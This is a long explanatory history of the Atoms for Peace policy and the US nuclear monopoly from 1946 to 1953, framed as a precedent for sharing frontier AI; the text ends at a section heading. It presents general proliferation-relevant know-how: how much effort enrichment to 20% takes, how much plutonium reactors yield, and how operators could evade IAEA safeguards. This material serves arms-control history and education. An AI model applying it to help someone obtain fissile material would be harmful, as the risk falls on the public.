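# Atoms for Peace and the spread of nuclear technology from a state monopoly

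## How reactors relate to bombs, and how the United States kept both secret

Atoms for Peace was a United States policy of sharing civilian nuclear technology with other countries. President Dwight D. Eisenhower announced it in a speech to the United Nations on December 8, 1953. It reversed a 1946 law under which the US government owned all the bomb material in the country and the plants that made it, and kept the know-how secret from allies as well as enemies. Over the following years, American agencies and companies supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries. Most of those countries never built a bomb. India, which had American heavy water and a Canadian reactor, tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, and people still argue over how much the sharing contributed. Governments now face a related choice about how much of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI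 models of their time, to share and on what terms.

Secrecy and sharing were both difficult because civilian and military nuclear work largely overlap. A State Department study group wrote in 1946 that the two were "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent," as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*.

### Fission and the two routes to a bomb

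Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus usually breaks into two lighter ones and releases energy, along with two or three new neutrons. If at least one of those neutrons, on average, splits another nucleus, the process sustains itself as a chain reaction. Reactors and bombs both depend on a chain reaction, which grows gradually when a reactor starts up and extremely fast in a bomb, according to the National Academies.

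Fissile material is uranium-235 or plutonium-239 in a form that can sustain a chain reaction. Getting enough of it is the hardest part of making a bomb. The two ways to get it both start from natural uranium, which is only about 0.7% uranium-235, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction.

Making a bomb from uranium requires enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are almost identical chemically and differ in mass by little more than 1%, so separating them takes large, expensive plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* describes enrichment as the main barrier to making a uranium bomb. The common type of power reactor runs on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%. "Highly enriched" means 20% or more, and weapons usually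 use about 90%.

Uranium enriched to 20% is much closer to weapons grade than those percentages suggest. In 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, about 7 kilograms are uranium-235. If none of that is lost, a plant must remove about 965 kilograms of uranium-238 to reach 20%, but only another 27 kilograms to reach 90%. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Uranium Enrichment* (2021) puts the work of reaching 20% at about nine-tenths of the effort needed for weapons-grade material.

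The plutonium route to a bomb uses a reactor. Uranium-238 in the core absorbs some of the neutrons and turns, over a few days, into plutonium-239. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, chemists can then dissolve the used fuel and separate out the plutonium without sorting isotopes, a process called reprocessing. The fuel is so radioactive that operators have to work by remote control behind heavy shielding, but a country with a decent chemical industry could manage the chemistry. American scientists developed reprocessing during the Second World War, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation recounts. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained plutonium they had recovered this way, while the Hiroshima bomb used enriched uranium.

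Plutonium from a civilian reactor has a different mix of isotopes from the plutonium weapons designers prefer. But *Fissile materials*, by Feiveson, Glaser and colleagues, counts plutonium of almost any isotopic composition as material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction.

A country can also skip both routes by buying, stealing or otherwise obtaining weapon-usable material, an option shown in a diagram in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Highly enriched fuel for a research reactor is such material, so a supplier who ships it has already done the difficult work of enriching the uranium.

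### Why some reactors make far more plutonium than others

Any reactor with uranium-238 in its fuel makes some plutonium. The amount depends mainly on how much heat the reactor produces and what the fuel contains.

A reactor fueled with natural uranium makes about one gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day, meaning one megawatt of heat sustained for a day. The physicists Richard Garwin and Georges Charpak gave this rule of thumb in *Megawatts and Megatons* (2002), in a passage that the blogger Milan quotes in *Arithmetic of power and plutonium*. One fission releases about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, so a megawatt-day, which is 8.64 × 10¹⁰ joules, requires about 2.7 × 10²¹ fissions. That many uranium-235 atoms weigh about one gram. In a natural-uranium core, uranium-238 captures slightly less than one neutron for every nucleus that splits, so the reactor makes nearly as much plutonium as it burns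 uranium-235.

Actual reactors come close to the rule. Garwin and Charpak give the example of the first production reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, which ran at 250 megawatts and made about 100 kilograms of plutonium a year; the rule predicts 91. The first Soviet production reactor did a little worse. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2010* (2010), the reactor ran at up to 190 megawatts and made up to 130 to 140 grams a day, or roughly three-quarters of a gram per megawatt-day at peak output.

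Natural uranium contains so little uranium-235 that a reactor running on it cannot lose many neutrons. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily than fast ones, so designers surround the fuel with a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down. Ordinary water does this well but absorbs too many neutrons to sustain a reaction in natural uranium. Heavy water, made with deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen, absorbs far fewer. According to the Nuclear Museum, Hans von Halban and Otto Frisch observed this difference in 1937, a year before the discovery of uranium fission. Graphite, which Hanford used, also works. A country with heavy water and uranium ore can therefore run a reactor without an enrichment plant. Its fuel will contain about 140 nuclei of uranium-238 for every one of uranium-235, so nearly all of it is raw material for plutonium.

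The small research reactors that the United States exported most widely in the 1950s and 1960s produced little plutonium. In a pool reactor, the core sits at the bottom of a tank of ordinary water, which cools it and slows the neutrons. The water also absorbs some neutrons, so the fuel has to be enriched to compensate. At 90% enrichment there is only one nucleus of uranium-238 for every nine of uranium-235, so the fuel contains little that could become plutonium. Pool reactors are also small. *Safeguards at research reactors*, a 1996 IAEA Bulletin article by Zuccaro-Labellarte and Fagerholm, gives their typical power as around or below 10 megawatts. A pool reactor running at 5 megawatts for 300 days a year would yield 1.5 kilograms of plutonium in that year even if it made plutonium at the same rate as a natural-uranium reactor, which it does not.

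The amount of plutonium a reactor makes can depend heavily on its fuel. As designed, Iran's 40-megawatt heavy-water reactor at Arak, the IR-40, would have made 7 to 9 kilograms of plutonium a year. *A Conversion Proposal for Iran's IR-40 Reactor with Reduced Plutonium Production* (2015) proposed cutting that to below 1 kilogram by changing only the composition of the fuel, while keeping the geometry of the core.

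Highly enriched fuel produces little plutonium, but the fresh fuel is itself bomb material. Lowering the enrichment reduces that danger but increases the plutonium in the used fuel. Glaser (2006), in *On the Proliferation Potential of Uranium Fuel for Research Reactors*, calculated both effects across a range of enrichments and concluded that the overall risk is lowest just under 20%. That supports the limit suppliers now use. However, the Union of Concerned Scientists has publicized an analysis in *Science* that calls for US weapons laboratories to reassess the risks of fuel enriched to between 10% and 20%.

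### Significant quantities and safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear technology and to inspect it, plans its inspections around a "significant quantity" of fissile material. This is the approximate amount at which nobody can rule out that a bomb could be made, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists these amounts with estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a weapon.

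| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched below 20%, or natural | 75 kg of uranium-235 (about 10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 3–12 months |

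The times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, including the non-nuclear parts of the bomb.

A significant quantity is a planning figure, and it is set fairly high. Garwin and Charpak estimate that about 6 kilograms of plutonium were enough for a bomb. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms. Critics at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed cutting the IAEA's figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, an argument repeated in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The figures have not changed, partly because of money. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium figure would mean inspecting about twice as often, and the agency is already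 short of funds.

These figures are used in safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection that works much like a financial audit. A government declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors check the records against what they find by counting fuel elements and measuring them with radiation detectors. They also seal containers and leave cameras running. They look for missing material and for signs that a declared reactor has been used to make undeclared plutonium. Under the broadest agreements, they also look for material and plants that the government never declared.

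The IAEA's list of ways an operator could cheat includes falsifying records, replacing real fuel with dummies, borrowing material from another site for the length of an inspection, and obstructing the inspectors. At research reactors, the most troublesome possibility is that someone places undeclared uranium in or next to the core, lets it absorb neutrons, and removes it before inspectors visit. Zuccaro-Labellarte and Fagerholm report that a reactor below about 25 megawatts cannot make a significant quantity of plutonium in a year this way. That fits the rule of thumb that a 25-megawatt reactor makes at most 9 kilograms in a year of uninterrupted running. They acknowledge that smaller amounts, such as 2 kilograms a year or less, are much harder to detect, particularly where inspectors come once a year and announce the visit. Only in the 1990s did inspectors begin taking swipe samples, which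 can detect traces of plutonium left by chemical processing.

Past cases support this worry. *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards for Research Reactors* (2016), from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), cites misuse and diversion in half a dozen countries, much of it discovered long afterwards. Reid (2016), summarizing the laboratory's work, notes that inspectors visit reactors below 25 megawatts less than once a year.

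Some safeguards agreements cover only the reactors, fuel or equipment that they list, so a government can run an uninspected plant nearby without breaking them. Inspectors also have no power to stop a government from taking material. They offer a good chance of early warning, which a government considering cheating has to take into account, but the IAEA concedes that "absolute assurance" is impossible. Safeguards cannot track the knowledge that engineers gain by running a reactor.

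### Wartime secrecy and the Smyth Report

In the early 1940s there were no inspectors, and the United States relied on secrecy. President Franklin D. Roosevelt kept the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build the bomb, so secret that his vice president, Harry Truman, learned of it only after Roosevelt's death in April 1945.

The United States had to share some of its secrets with allies who could contribute to the work. In August 1943 Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, signed the Quebec Agreement, which set the terms of their countries' atomic collaboration. Neither country would pass atomic information to anyone else without the other's consent. The Arms Control Association calls it the world's first nuclear nonproliferation accord. In the agreement, Churchill also left it to the US president to decide what industrial advantages Britain might draw from the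 work after the war. The United States meanwhile tried to buy up the world's supplies of uranium and of thorium, another metal from which a reactor can breed fissile material.

Some of the people closest to the project doubted that the secrecy could last. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt to tell the world about the bomb and plan for international control before an arms race began. Bohr failed to persuade Roosevelt but won over Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the officials who oversaw the project. They reasoned that other countries would soon be able to build their own bombs, so international control would be safer.

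Then, on August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government itself published a book-length account of the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge of the project, had commissioned it in 1944 from Henry DeWolf Smyth, a physicist at Princeton University. Its title was *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, but nearly everyone calls it the Smyth Report. Smyth explained fission and the chain reaction, the enrichment methods the project had tried, and how the Hanford reactors made plutonium. He left out how the bombs worked, including the use of explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium, and much of the chemistry and engineering that a builder would need.

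Groves had a practical reason for publishing so much. Thousands of scientists were about to return to their universities, and reporters were already asking them questions. Once the report was in print, they could talk about what was in it and nothing else. But any foreign physicist could now learn which approaches had worked. A government starting from scratch in 1945 could learn that a reactor could produce enough plutonium for a bomb, and Soviet publishers released a Russian translation early the next year. The information still secret was mostly engineering detail, which is valuable but which a determined country can work out for itself.

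### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Congress spent nearly a year deciding who should control atomic energy in peacetime. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry on The President and the Bomb begun by nuclear secrecy historian Alex Wellerstein, describes the debate. The Army backed the May-Johnson bill, which lost support because it gave the military too much power. Senator Brien McMahon's rival bill was initially close to the views of the Manhattan Project's scientists and emphasized research and openness. An early version had a section titled "Dissemination of Information," which called for releasing information as liberally as foreign and domestic policy allowed. According to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a section called "Control of Information" had replaced it by the time the bill reached Truman. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had broken in February 1946, while senators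 were still working on the text.

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 on August 1. It created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, and gave it control over almost everything nuclear. The president appointed the AEC's five members, and the Senate confirmed them.

All fissile material in the United States became the property of the AEC, which compensated any previous owners. The AEC could lend it out for research, medicine or licensed uses, but could not lend any one applicant enough for a bomb, or lend any to a foreign government. Private citizens could not import or export fissile material, or take part, "directly or indirectly," in making it abroad, so an American company could not help build a plutonium-producing reactor overseas. People could still own uranium ore, but they needed a license to sell or export it once it was mined.

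The AEC also became the sole owner of every plant that could produce fissile material, except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. A reactor running on natural or lightly enriched uranium always makes plutonium, so a nuclear power station would have counted as a production plant. An electric utility could buy surplus heat or power from the AEC, but it could not own the reactor. Even for uses that produced no fissile material, the AEC could not issue a license until it had sent Congress a report through the president and Congress had then been in session for 90 days.

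*Information.* The Act created a new legal category, Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, and using that material to generate power. Everything in those fields was secret unless the AEC decided that publication would do no harm. Ordinarily an official has to decide that a document is secret, but a calculation in these fields was secret from the moment somebody made it, which is why lawyers later called such information "born secret." According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*, the Act was the first US statute to set up a program for restricting information, and it continued the Manhattan Project's controls in peacetime. Nobody could see Restricted Data under an AEC contract or license until the FBI had investigated their character, associations and loyalty.

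*Other countries.* The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred the United States from exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other nations until Congress declared by joint resolution that effective international safeguards existed. The ban made no exception for Britain, the partner in the Quebec Agreement. But the Act also outlined a bargain. One of its stated purposes was to share industrial information "on a reciprocal basis" once someone had devised enforceable safeguards. A treaty, or an agreement approved by Congress, would override any provision of the Act that conflicted with it.

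The Act barred patents on inventions useful only for producing fissile material or for atomic weapons, and revoked existing ones, with compensation. Anyone who made an invention useful for either purpose had to describe it to the AEC or in a patent application, normally within 60 days. Inventors could still patent civilian uses of atomic energy, but the AEC could let every licensee use such a patent in return for a reasonable royalty. A company thinking of investing in reactor research therefore could not count on keeping the results to itself.

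*Penalties.* Illegally producing, holding or exporting fissile material carried up to five years in prison. Passing on Restricted Data with reason to believe it would harm the United States or help a foreign nation carried up to ten years. The maximum rose to twenty years if the intent was to give a foreign nation an advantage. If the intent was to injure the United States, the sentence could be life imprisonment or death, but only if the jury recommended it. Because the law covered "any foreign nation," a scientist who meant to help an ally also risked twenty years.

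The Act was severe, but Congress opened it by acknowledging that it could not yet tell what civilian atomic energy would do to society, and that any law on the subject would "necessarily be subject to revision from time to time." Congress made the first small revision to the rules on sharing in October 1951, when *Public Law 235* (1951) allowed certain Restricted Data to go to other nations, under conditions.

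## How the American monopoly broke down, 1946–1953

### The plan for international ownership

While senators were still debating McMahon's bill in early 1946, the State Department was considering whether an international agency should own the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, as an alternative to national monopolies. Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson chaired the committee in charge, which included Bush, Conant and Groves. The committee gave the detailed work to five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned electricity producer. Their physicist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory during the war.

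In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected a system in which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. They did so partly because civilian and military work overlapped so much that cheating would be hard to detect. They cited an estimate that guarding a single enrichment plant against diversion would take 300 inspectors, who would have to watch people as well as instruments. Inspectors would also have to know as much as the operators, and few able scientists would want a job auditing and looking for bad faith. Countries would also have a reason to cheat if they feared that others were cheating.

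The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed that an Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium and the plants that turned it into fissile material. Universities, companies and governments could still do research and other safe work. Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, so control of the ore would make everything else easier to police. The authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, and any government that seized those on its territory would alert all the others.

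The plan, usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, required the United States to give up a monopoly that the report expected it to lose anyway. It predicted that the American position would have "changed profoundly" within five to twenty years. Under the plan, the United States would have to start sharing knowledge early but could hand over plants, stockpiles and skilled workers gradually. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed to open negotiations might take as much as a year off a five-year bomb program, but the consultants thought nobody could estimate the saving reliably.

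Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, and Baruch made it stricter. According to the Arms Control Association, he added sanctions even for minor violations and proposed sending serious ones to a new security council in which no country had a veto. The United States would keep its bombs, of which it then had nine, until the controls were working. The Soviet ambassador, Andrei Gromyko, refused to put any part of the Soviet economy under foreign control. He wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first and then accept a weaker inspection agency.

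Baruch's changes gave Soviet diplomats more to object to, but the original plan might also have failed, because it too would have put Soviet mines under an international agency and it set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. *Atoms for Peace* (Pandey, 2011) recounts that the talks continued for about two more years without result. The United States was left to rely on secrecy and its nuclear lead.

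### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, less than three and a half years after the consultants finished their work. Acheson's committee had seriously doubted that any country besides Britain or Canada could build a bomb within five years. Pandey notes that the test surprised American scientists, who had expected the Soviet Union to need much longer.

Spies had helped the Soviet program. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who went to Los Alamos with the British team, passed secrets to Soviet agents and confessed in January 1950. The first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. It is uncertain how much time the espionage saved. The committee's estimate of up to a year covered mainly theoretical information, and Fuchs had also given away details of the bomb's design, so the saving may have been larger. But Soviet engineers still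 had to find uranium, build reactors and separate plutonium. Even if espionage saved them two years, they would have had a bomb by 1951 without it, two years before Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace.

The test changed what American officials hoped to prevent. In April 1950 the National Security Council completed NSC 68, a strategy paper that concentrated on how many bombs the Soviet Union would have. According to *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), a set of lecture notes, the planners thought that a decisive attack would have to destroy 100 American cities and that only about half of the Soviet bombs would reach their targets. They therefore set the danger point at 200 bombs, which they expected the Soviet Union to have by mid-1954. A panel under Oppenheimer, which Truman appointed in 1952, also worried chiefly about the size of the stockpiles. Keeping basic reactor knowledge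 from Norway or Belgium did nothing to reduce the number of Soviet bombs.

### Britain builds its own

British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, and their government had expected to remain a partner under the Quebec Agreement. After the 1946 Act cut Britain off, ministers secretly decided in January 1947 to build a bomb alone. Their scientists could rebuild much of what they needed from memory, though they had to repeat much expensive engineering.

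Britain also had a claim on uranium because it and the United States bought ore jointly. The State Department's *A Program for Tripartite Negotiations* (1949) called for prompt talks with Britain and Canada because the arrangements for dividing the ore were about to expire. That August, according to the newspaper story *Britain Seeks Uranium From Belgian Congo* (Papers Past), British officials asked for at least a quarter of the output of the Belgian Congo, the main source.

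For a time a bargain seemed possible. *Uranium Output of Belgian Congo*, a story in the New Zealand newspaper the *Press* on February 1, 1950, reported that a British official had suggested Britain might not make bombs if the United States stored some of its own in Britain. British police arrested Fuchs the next day, which made it much harder to argue in Washington for sharing secrets with Britain. Britain tested its bomb off the coast of Australia on October 3, 1952. If the newspaper was right, American secrecy may have lost the United States a chance to keep its closest ally from building a bomb.

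### Reactors in Canada, France and Norway

Canada's first reactor, ZEEP, started up in September 1945 as part of the wartime collaboration. Several scientists who had worked in France before the war joined the Canadian project, including Lew Kowarski and Bertrand Goldschmidt. Both later worked on the French program, where they could use what they had learned during the war even though the 1946 Act restricted the sharing of American documents. France started its own reactor, Zoé, in December 1948.

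Norway is a better test of denial, because its scientists had no such experience and repeatedly asked for help. Forland (1997) tells the story in *Norway's Nuclear Odyssey*. At the start of the war, Norway was the world's only producer of heavy water, a by-product of making fertilizer, so it could run a reactor on natural uranium. In August 1946, two of its scientists, Gunnar Randers and Odd Dahl, toured American laboratories just before the new law took effect. Their hosts told them Norway could afford a small reactor but not a bomb. The following July, the Norwegian parliament approved five million kroner for a reactor at Kjeller, near Oslo, from money the defense ministry had intended for long-range artillery.

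The Norwegians lacked uranium. The United States and Britain controlled all the supply in the West, and none was for sale on the open market. In 1948 Norwegian officials asked London for five tons of uranium metal, and British officials told them there was a shortage. The Norwegians then asked whether a British plant could refine ore from a small deposit in southern Norway. The British Embassy told Washington in a note that London was inclined to agree. London reasoned that the work would take up little of the plant's capacity and reveal nothing about it, whereas a refusal would lead the Norwegians to build a refinery that an invader could capture.

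In late 1948, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff argued for refusing Norway's request in a memorandum titled *Norwegian Efforts in the Atomic Energy Field*. The chiefs conceded that the refining process was "not highly secret" and that Norway might turn to France. But they feared that other countries would make the same request and that Soviet forces might capture Norway's material. They also worried that secrets learned at the plant would leak and shorten the American monopoly on the bomb, which ended less than a year later.

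The French did offer to refine the ore, and in 1949 they also offered uranium and their method of extracting plutonium. In return they wanted a formal agreement and secrecy about the plutonium work. The Norwegian government turned them down in March 1950, partly because it feared how the Americans would react to an agreement with a program headed by a Communist, Frédéric Joliot-Curie. Randers also hesitated because he wanted to publish everything his team did, to show the Americans that secrecy could not stop others from doing nuclear research.

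Help came from the Netherlands, which had been hiding a small stock of uranium oxide. In 1950 the two countries began working together, and British officials agreed to exchange ready-to-use uranium metal for the oxide, with or without American consent. According to Forland, the British may have wanted to stop France from taking the lead in European nuclear research. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Internationale projecten*, a Dutch history of the project, puts the amount of oxide exchanged at six tons. The reactor started up in 1951.

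The effort to hold Norway back had little to do with bombs. The Kjeller reactor ran at 250 kilowatts. At one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, it would have had to run continuously for almost 90 years to make a significant quantity, 8 kilograms. The Norwegians did gain experience, and by 1954 they had extracted their first few milligrams of plutonium.

### Belgium's price for uranium

The United States could not make bombs without foreign ore, and most of the best ore came from the Belgian Congo. In September 1944, the United States and Britain made an agreement with Belgium, which is attached to *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs to the American Ambassador* (Spaak, 1944). Under the agreement, which was a military secret, Belgium would deliver ore containing about 3.44 million pounds of uranium oxide and then give the two governments first refusal on Congo uranium and thorium for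 ten more years. Belgium could not use the ore for energy without their consent, but section 9(a) required them to let Belgium take part "on equitable terms" if they ever used it for commercial energy.

Section 9(a) promised civilian knowledge, but the 1946 Act made that promise difficult to keep. The State Department (1947) assured Belgium that the United States would honor it "when the time comes," but explained that research had not yet reached that stage. Meanwhile, Belgian politicians wanted to know what was happening to the ore. In August 1949 the prime minister told parliament that no secret treaty for delivering uranium existed. A month later the foreign minister, Paul van Zeeland, went over the 1944 text with an American official. Arneson's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that van Zeeland and his ambassador satisfied themselves that the text was an "agreement" but not a "treaty."

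Van Zeeland had told the Americans earlier in September that he had nothing to raise about the agreement. But after Truman announced the Soviet test on September 23, van Zeeland asked whether Belgium might have a research reactor, perhaps in the Congo if Belgium was not safe enough, or whether Belgian scientists could join American reactor work.

The talks that followed lasted well over a year. In the State Department's *Statement of the Position of the United States and the United Kingdom*, from April 1951, the buyers argued that they already paid well, since the price had risen from $1.45 a pound in 1945 to $3.40, and that uranium had almost no use except in bombs, which protected Belgium too. They offered technical help and $8 million for a Belgian atomic program.

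The *Statement of the Position of the Government of Belgium*, sent in June, rejected this as too little, because the deposits were limited and the buyers were paying at least $2 a pound more for ore from Colorado. Belgium wanted a higher tax on Congo uranium and warned that a settlement that ignored the Congo would give hostile propagandists an example of "economic imperialism." Yet it planned to spend part of the tax revenue on atomic research in Belgium. The State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of Anglo-American-Belgian Representatives at the Department of State* (1951) record that, at a meeting on June 11, a British diplomat doubted that this research would do anything for the Congo.

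The Atomic Energy Commission then approved an agreement that gave the Congo more revenue and Belgium technical assistance. Buying up the world's uranium had slowed Norway, but it had also let Belgium demand nuclear knowledge. It did not stop the Soviet Union, which had mines at home and in Eastern Europe.

### What denial delayed, and what it cost

| Country | First reactor | Time after first US reactor | First bomb test | Time after first US test |
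|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | December 1942 | – | July 1945 | – |
| Canada | September 1945 | 2 years 9 months | none | – |
| Soviet Union | December 1946 | 4 years | August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| Britain | August 1947 | 4 years 8 months | October 1952 | 7 years 3 months |
| France | December 1948 | 6 years | February 1960 | 14 years 7 months |
| Norway | July 1951 | 8 years 7 months | none | – |

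Secrecy explains only part of these gaps, since war damage, lack of money and political priorities also held countries back. Where the records allow a guess, denial delayed countries by a year or two. Norway, for example, first asked Britain for uranium metal in 1947 or 1948 and got it through the Dutch swap in 1950 or soon after. Materials and equipment were easier to withhold than ideas, and the American lead in them lasted longer. In 1953 the United States still had far more fissile material than anyone else, and more plants to make it. But any industrial country with uranium and a few good physicists could build a small reactor, with or without American permission.

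Refusing to help also did diplomatic damage. Villard (1950), in *The Chargé in Norway to the Secretary of State*, passed on a warning from Randers that the smaller European countries no longer expected much American help. Norwegian, Dutch and French scientists were discussing a union to exchange raw materials and skills, and Randers thought that Sweden, Switzerland and Portugal might join. He added that the French knew nothing the Soviet Union did not already know. Randers wanted American help and had good reason to make refusal sound harmful, but the Dutch had just agreed to supply his uranium. Villard asked Washington for some answer, even a negative one, because the scientists seemed determined to go ahead "by every possible means."

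According to the Arms Control Association, American officials also feared that the Soviet Union was making progress and would soon be able to offer other countries peaceful nuclear help. If the United States was still refusing to share, the Soviet government would win a huge propaganda victory, especially in the developing world.

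## Eisenhower's 1953 speech and the propaganda campaign around it

### The Oppenheimer panel and Operation Candor

Atoms for Peace grew out of a plan to tell Americans how dangerous the arms race had become. In January 1953, just before Eisenhower took office, Oppenheimer's panel sent its final report to Secretary of State Acheson. According to *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program*, the panel thought that the Soviet Union might be able to ruin the American economy beyond recovery with as few as 600 bombs, which it could have within a few years. On the most optimistic assumptions, including much better air defenses, the Soviets would need 15,000. The panel thought that, for the time being, American defenders would be lucky to stop one attacker in five.

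The panel feared that one side might strike first to keep the other from building a decisive stockpile. It advised the next president to be far more open with both the American public and the Soviet government about American weapons and the arms race. It also concluded that any limits on stockpiles would have to work without intrusive inspections, because the Soviet government would otherwise reject them, as it had rejected the Baruch Plan.

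Oppenheimer briefed the new administration and published some of the findings in the journal *Foreign Affairs* in July. He wrote that until Americans had "looked this tiger in the eye," they were in danger of backing into it. The blogger johnw quotes the line in *Drafting the Speech that Would Initiate Operation Candor*.

Eisenhower took up the idea and gave the project, called Operation Candor, to C. D. Jackson, his adviser on psychological warfare and a former publisher of *Fortune* magazine. According to the Eisenhower Foundation, a memorandum of July 22 proposed six fifteen-minute radio and television programs about the "Age of Peril." A press report from August, preserved in the CIA's files as *The Cabinet: Operation Candor*, described a plan for seven major speeches. Eisenhower would give the first in early October and reveal secret information about the American and Soviet atomic positions.

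Eisenhower complained that the drafts described a Soviet attack and an American counterattack, with "bang-bang, no hope, no way out at the end." He did not want to scare the country to death. Johnw asks whether the fault lay in the drafts or in the situation, since an honest account of the arms race in 1953 had no obvious way out. Some officials opposed candor for other reasons. The newspaper columnist Alsop reported in September that they feared frank talk about Soviet strength would cause political trouble or a loss of public confidence.

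The subject became more urgent in early August, when the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, announced that his country had the secret of the hydrogen bomb. Within days the Soviet Union tested a 0.4-megaton weapon, about 20 times as powerful as its first bomb. Norberg (1953), in *Project Candor Adviser Proposes Using Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Claims*, suggested using Malenkov's announcement to draw attention to American scientific and industrial strength.

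### The idea of a fissile-material bank

Eisenhower came up with the hopeful part of the speech himself. In a letter to a journalist, *C. D. Jackson Explains the Origins and Development*, Jackson (1955) traced it to a memorandum the president sent in August 1953 to Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the AEC. The idea was for each side to give fissile material to an international pool for peaceful use. In September Robert Cutler, the national security adviser, asked Strauss for his opinion.

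The plan favored the United States because it had more fissile material. Krige's *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence* quotes a suggestion from Eisenhower's aides that each side contribute "X," an amount the United States could spare but which "it would be difficult for the Soviets to match." Suppose the United States had enough material for 1,000 bombs and the Soviet Union enough for 100, and each gave up enough for 50. The United States would lose 5% of its stock and the Soviet Union half. If the contributions continued, the Soviet Union might never accumulate enough for the knockout blow that American planners feared.

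The pool had two other attractions. It did not require inspectors on Soviet territory, the issue that had helped defeat the Baruch Plan, and Eisenhower and his staff called the pool "Baruch by the backdoor." It would also appeal to poorer countries, so staying out would hurt the Soviet government politically.

Strauss (1953), in *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities*, replied on September 17 that the pool deserved more study but was impractical for the moment, because the United States knew too little about Soviet stockpiles and production. Without that information, nobody could tell whether a Soviet contribution was half the country's stock or a twentieth. Strauss also warned that hydrogen bombs would undercut the plan, since they needed only a fraction of the fissile material for the same explosive power. To make theft difficult,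 he suggested that the agency could dissolve the material in so much liquid that a thief would need a supertanker full of it to make one bomb.

The drafting continued through the autumn. The White House's *Briefing memo for Saturday's "Candor" breakfast* (1953), prepared for October 3, collected the views of six senior officials, including Strauss and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles. They had been asked for personal replies, not ones prepared by their staffs. Draft number five, from November 28, was still top secret and covered in handwritten changes. In early December Eisenhower showed the text to Churchill and the French leaders in Bermuda before flying to New York.

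### The speech of December 8

Much of Operation Candor survived in the first half of the speech. Eisenhower (1953) said in *Atoms for Peace Speech* that atomic weapons had "virtually achieved conventional status within our armed services." He told the General Assembly that the United States had carried out 42 test explosions since 1945 and that its newer atomic bombs were more than 25 times as powerful as the first ones. The American stockpile grew daily and already had many times the explosive power of all the bombs and shells of the Second World War. But he also said that the American monopoly had ended, that the knowledge several countries already had would eventually spread to others, and that even a great lead in weapons could not prevent terrible damage from a surprise attack.

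Eisenhower then offered private talks between the United States and the other main powers to seek a solution to the atomic arms race, as the General Assembly had suggested ten days earlier. He also proposed that the governments "principally involved," including the Soviet Union, begin giving natural uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to an international atomic energy agency under the United Nations.

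The agency would store and guard the material. Its more important job would be to distribute it for peaceful uses in medicine, agriculture and above all electricity for "the power-starved areas of the world." Eisenhower left the ratio of contributions to the private talks, so the speech did not commit anyone to equal shares. He admitted that the first contributions would be small, but argued that starting small would let governments begin without first agreeing on a worldwide system of inspection.

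He also assured his audience that peaceful atomic power was "no dream of the future." Although the physics was sound, the claim was misleading about the economics. Eisenhower privately doubted that nuclear power would be economical, and the Arms Control Association quotes an American assessment that atomic power was unlikely to be competitive for a decade or more.

The delegates applauded loudly, and according to Krige, Eisenhower was almost in tears. The 1946 Act still barred the United States from doing most of what he had proposed, and he promised to submit any resulting plan to Congress.

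### The New Look

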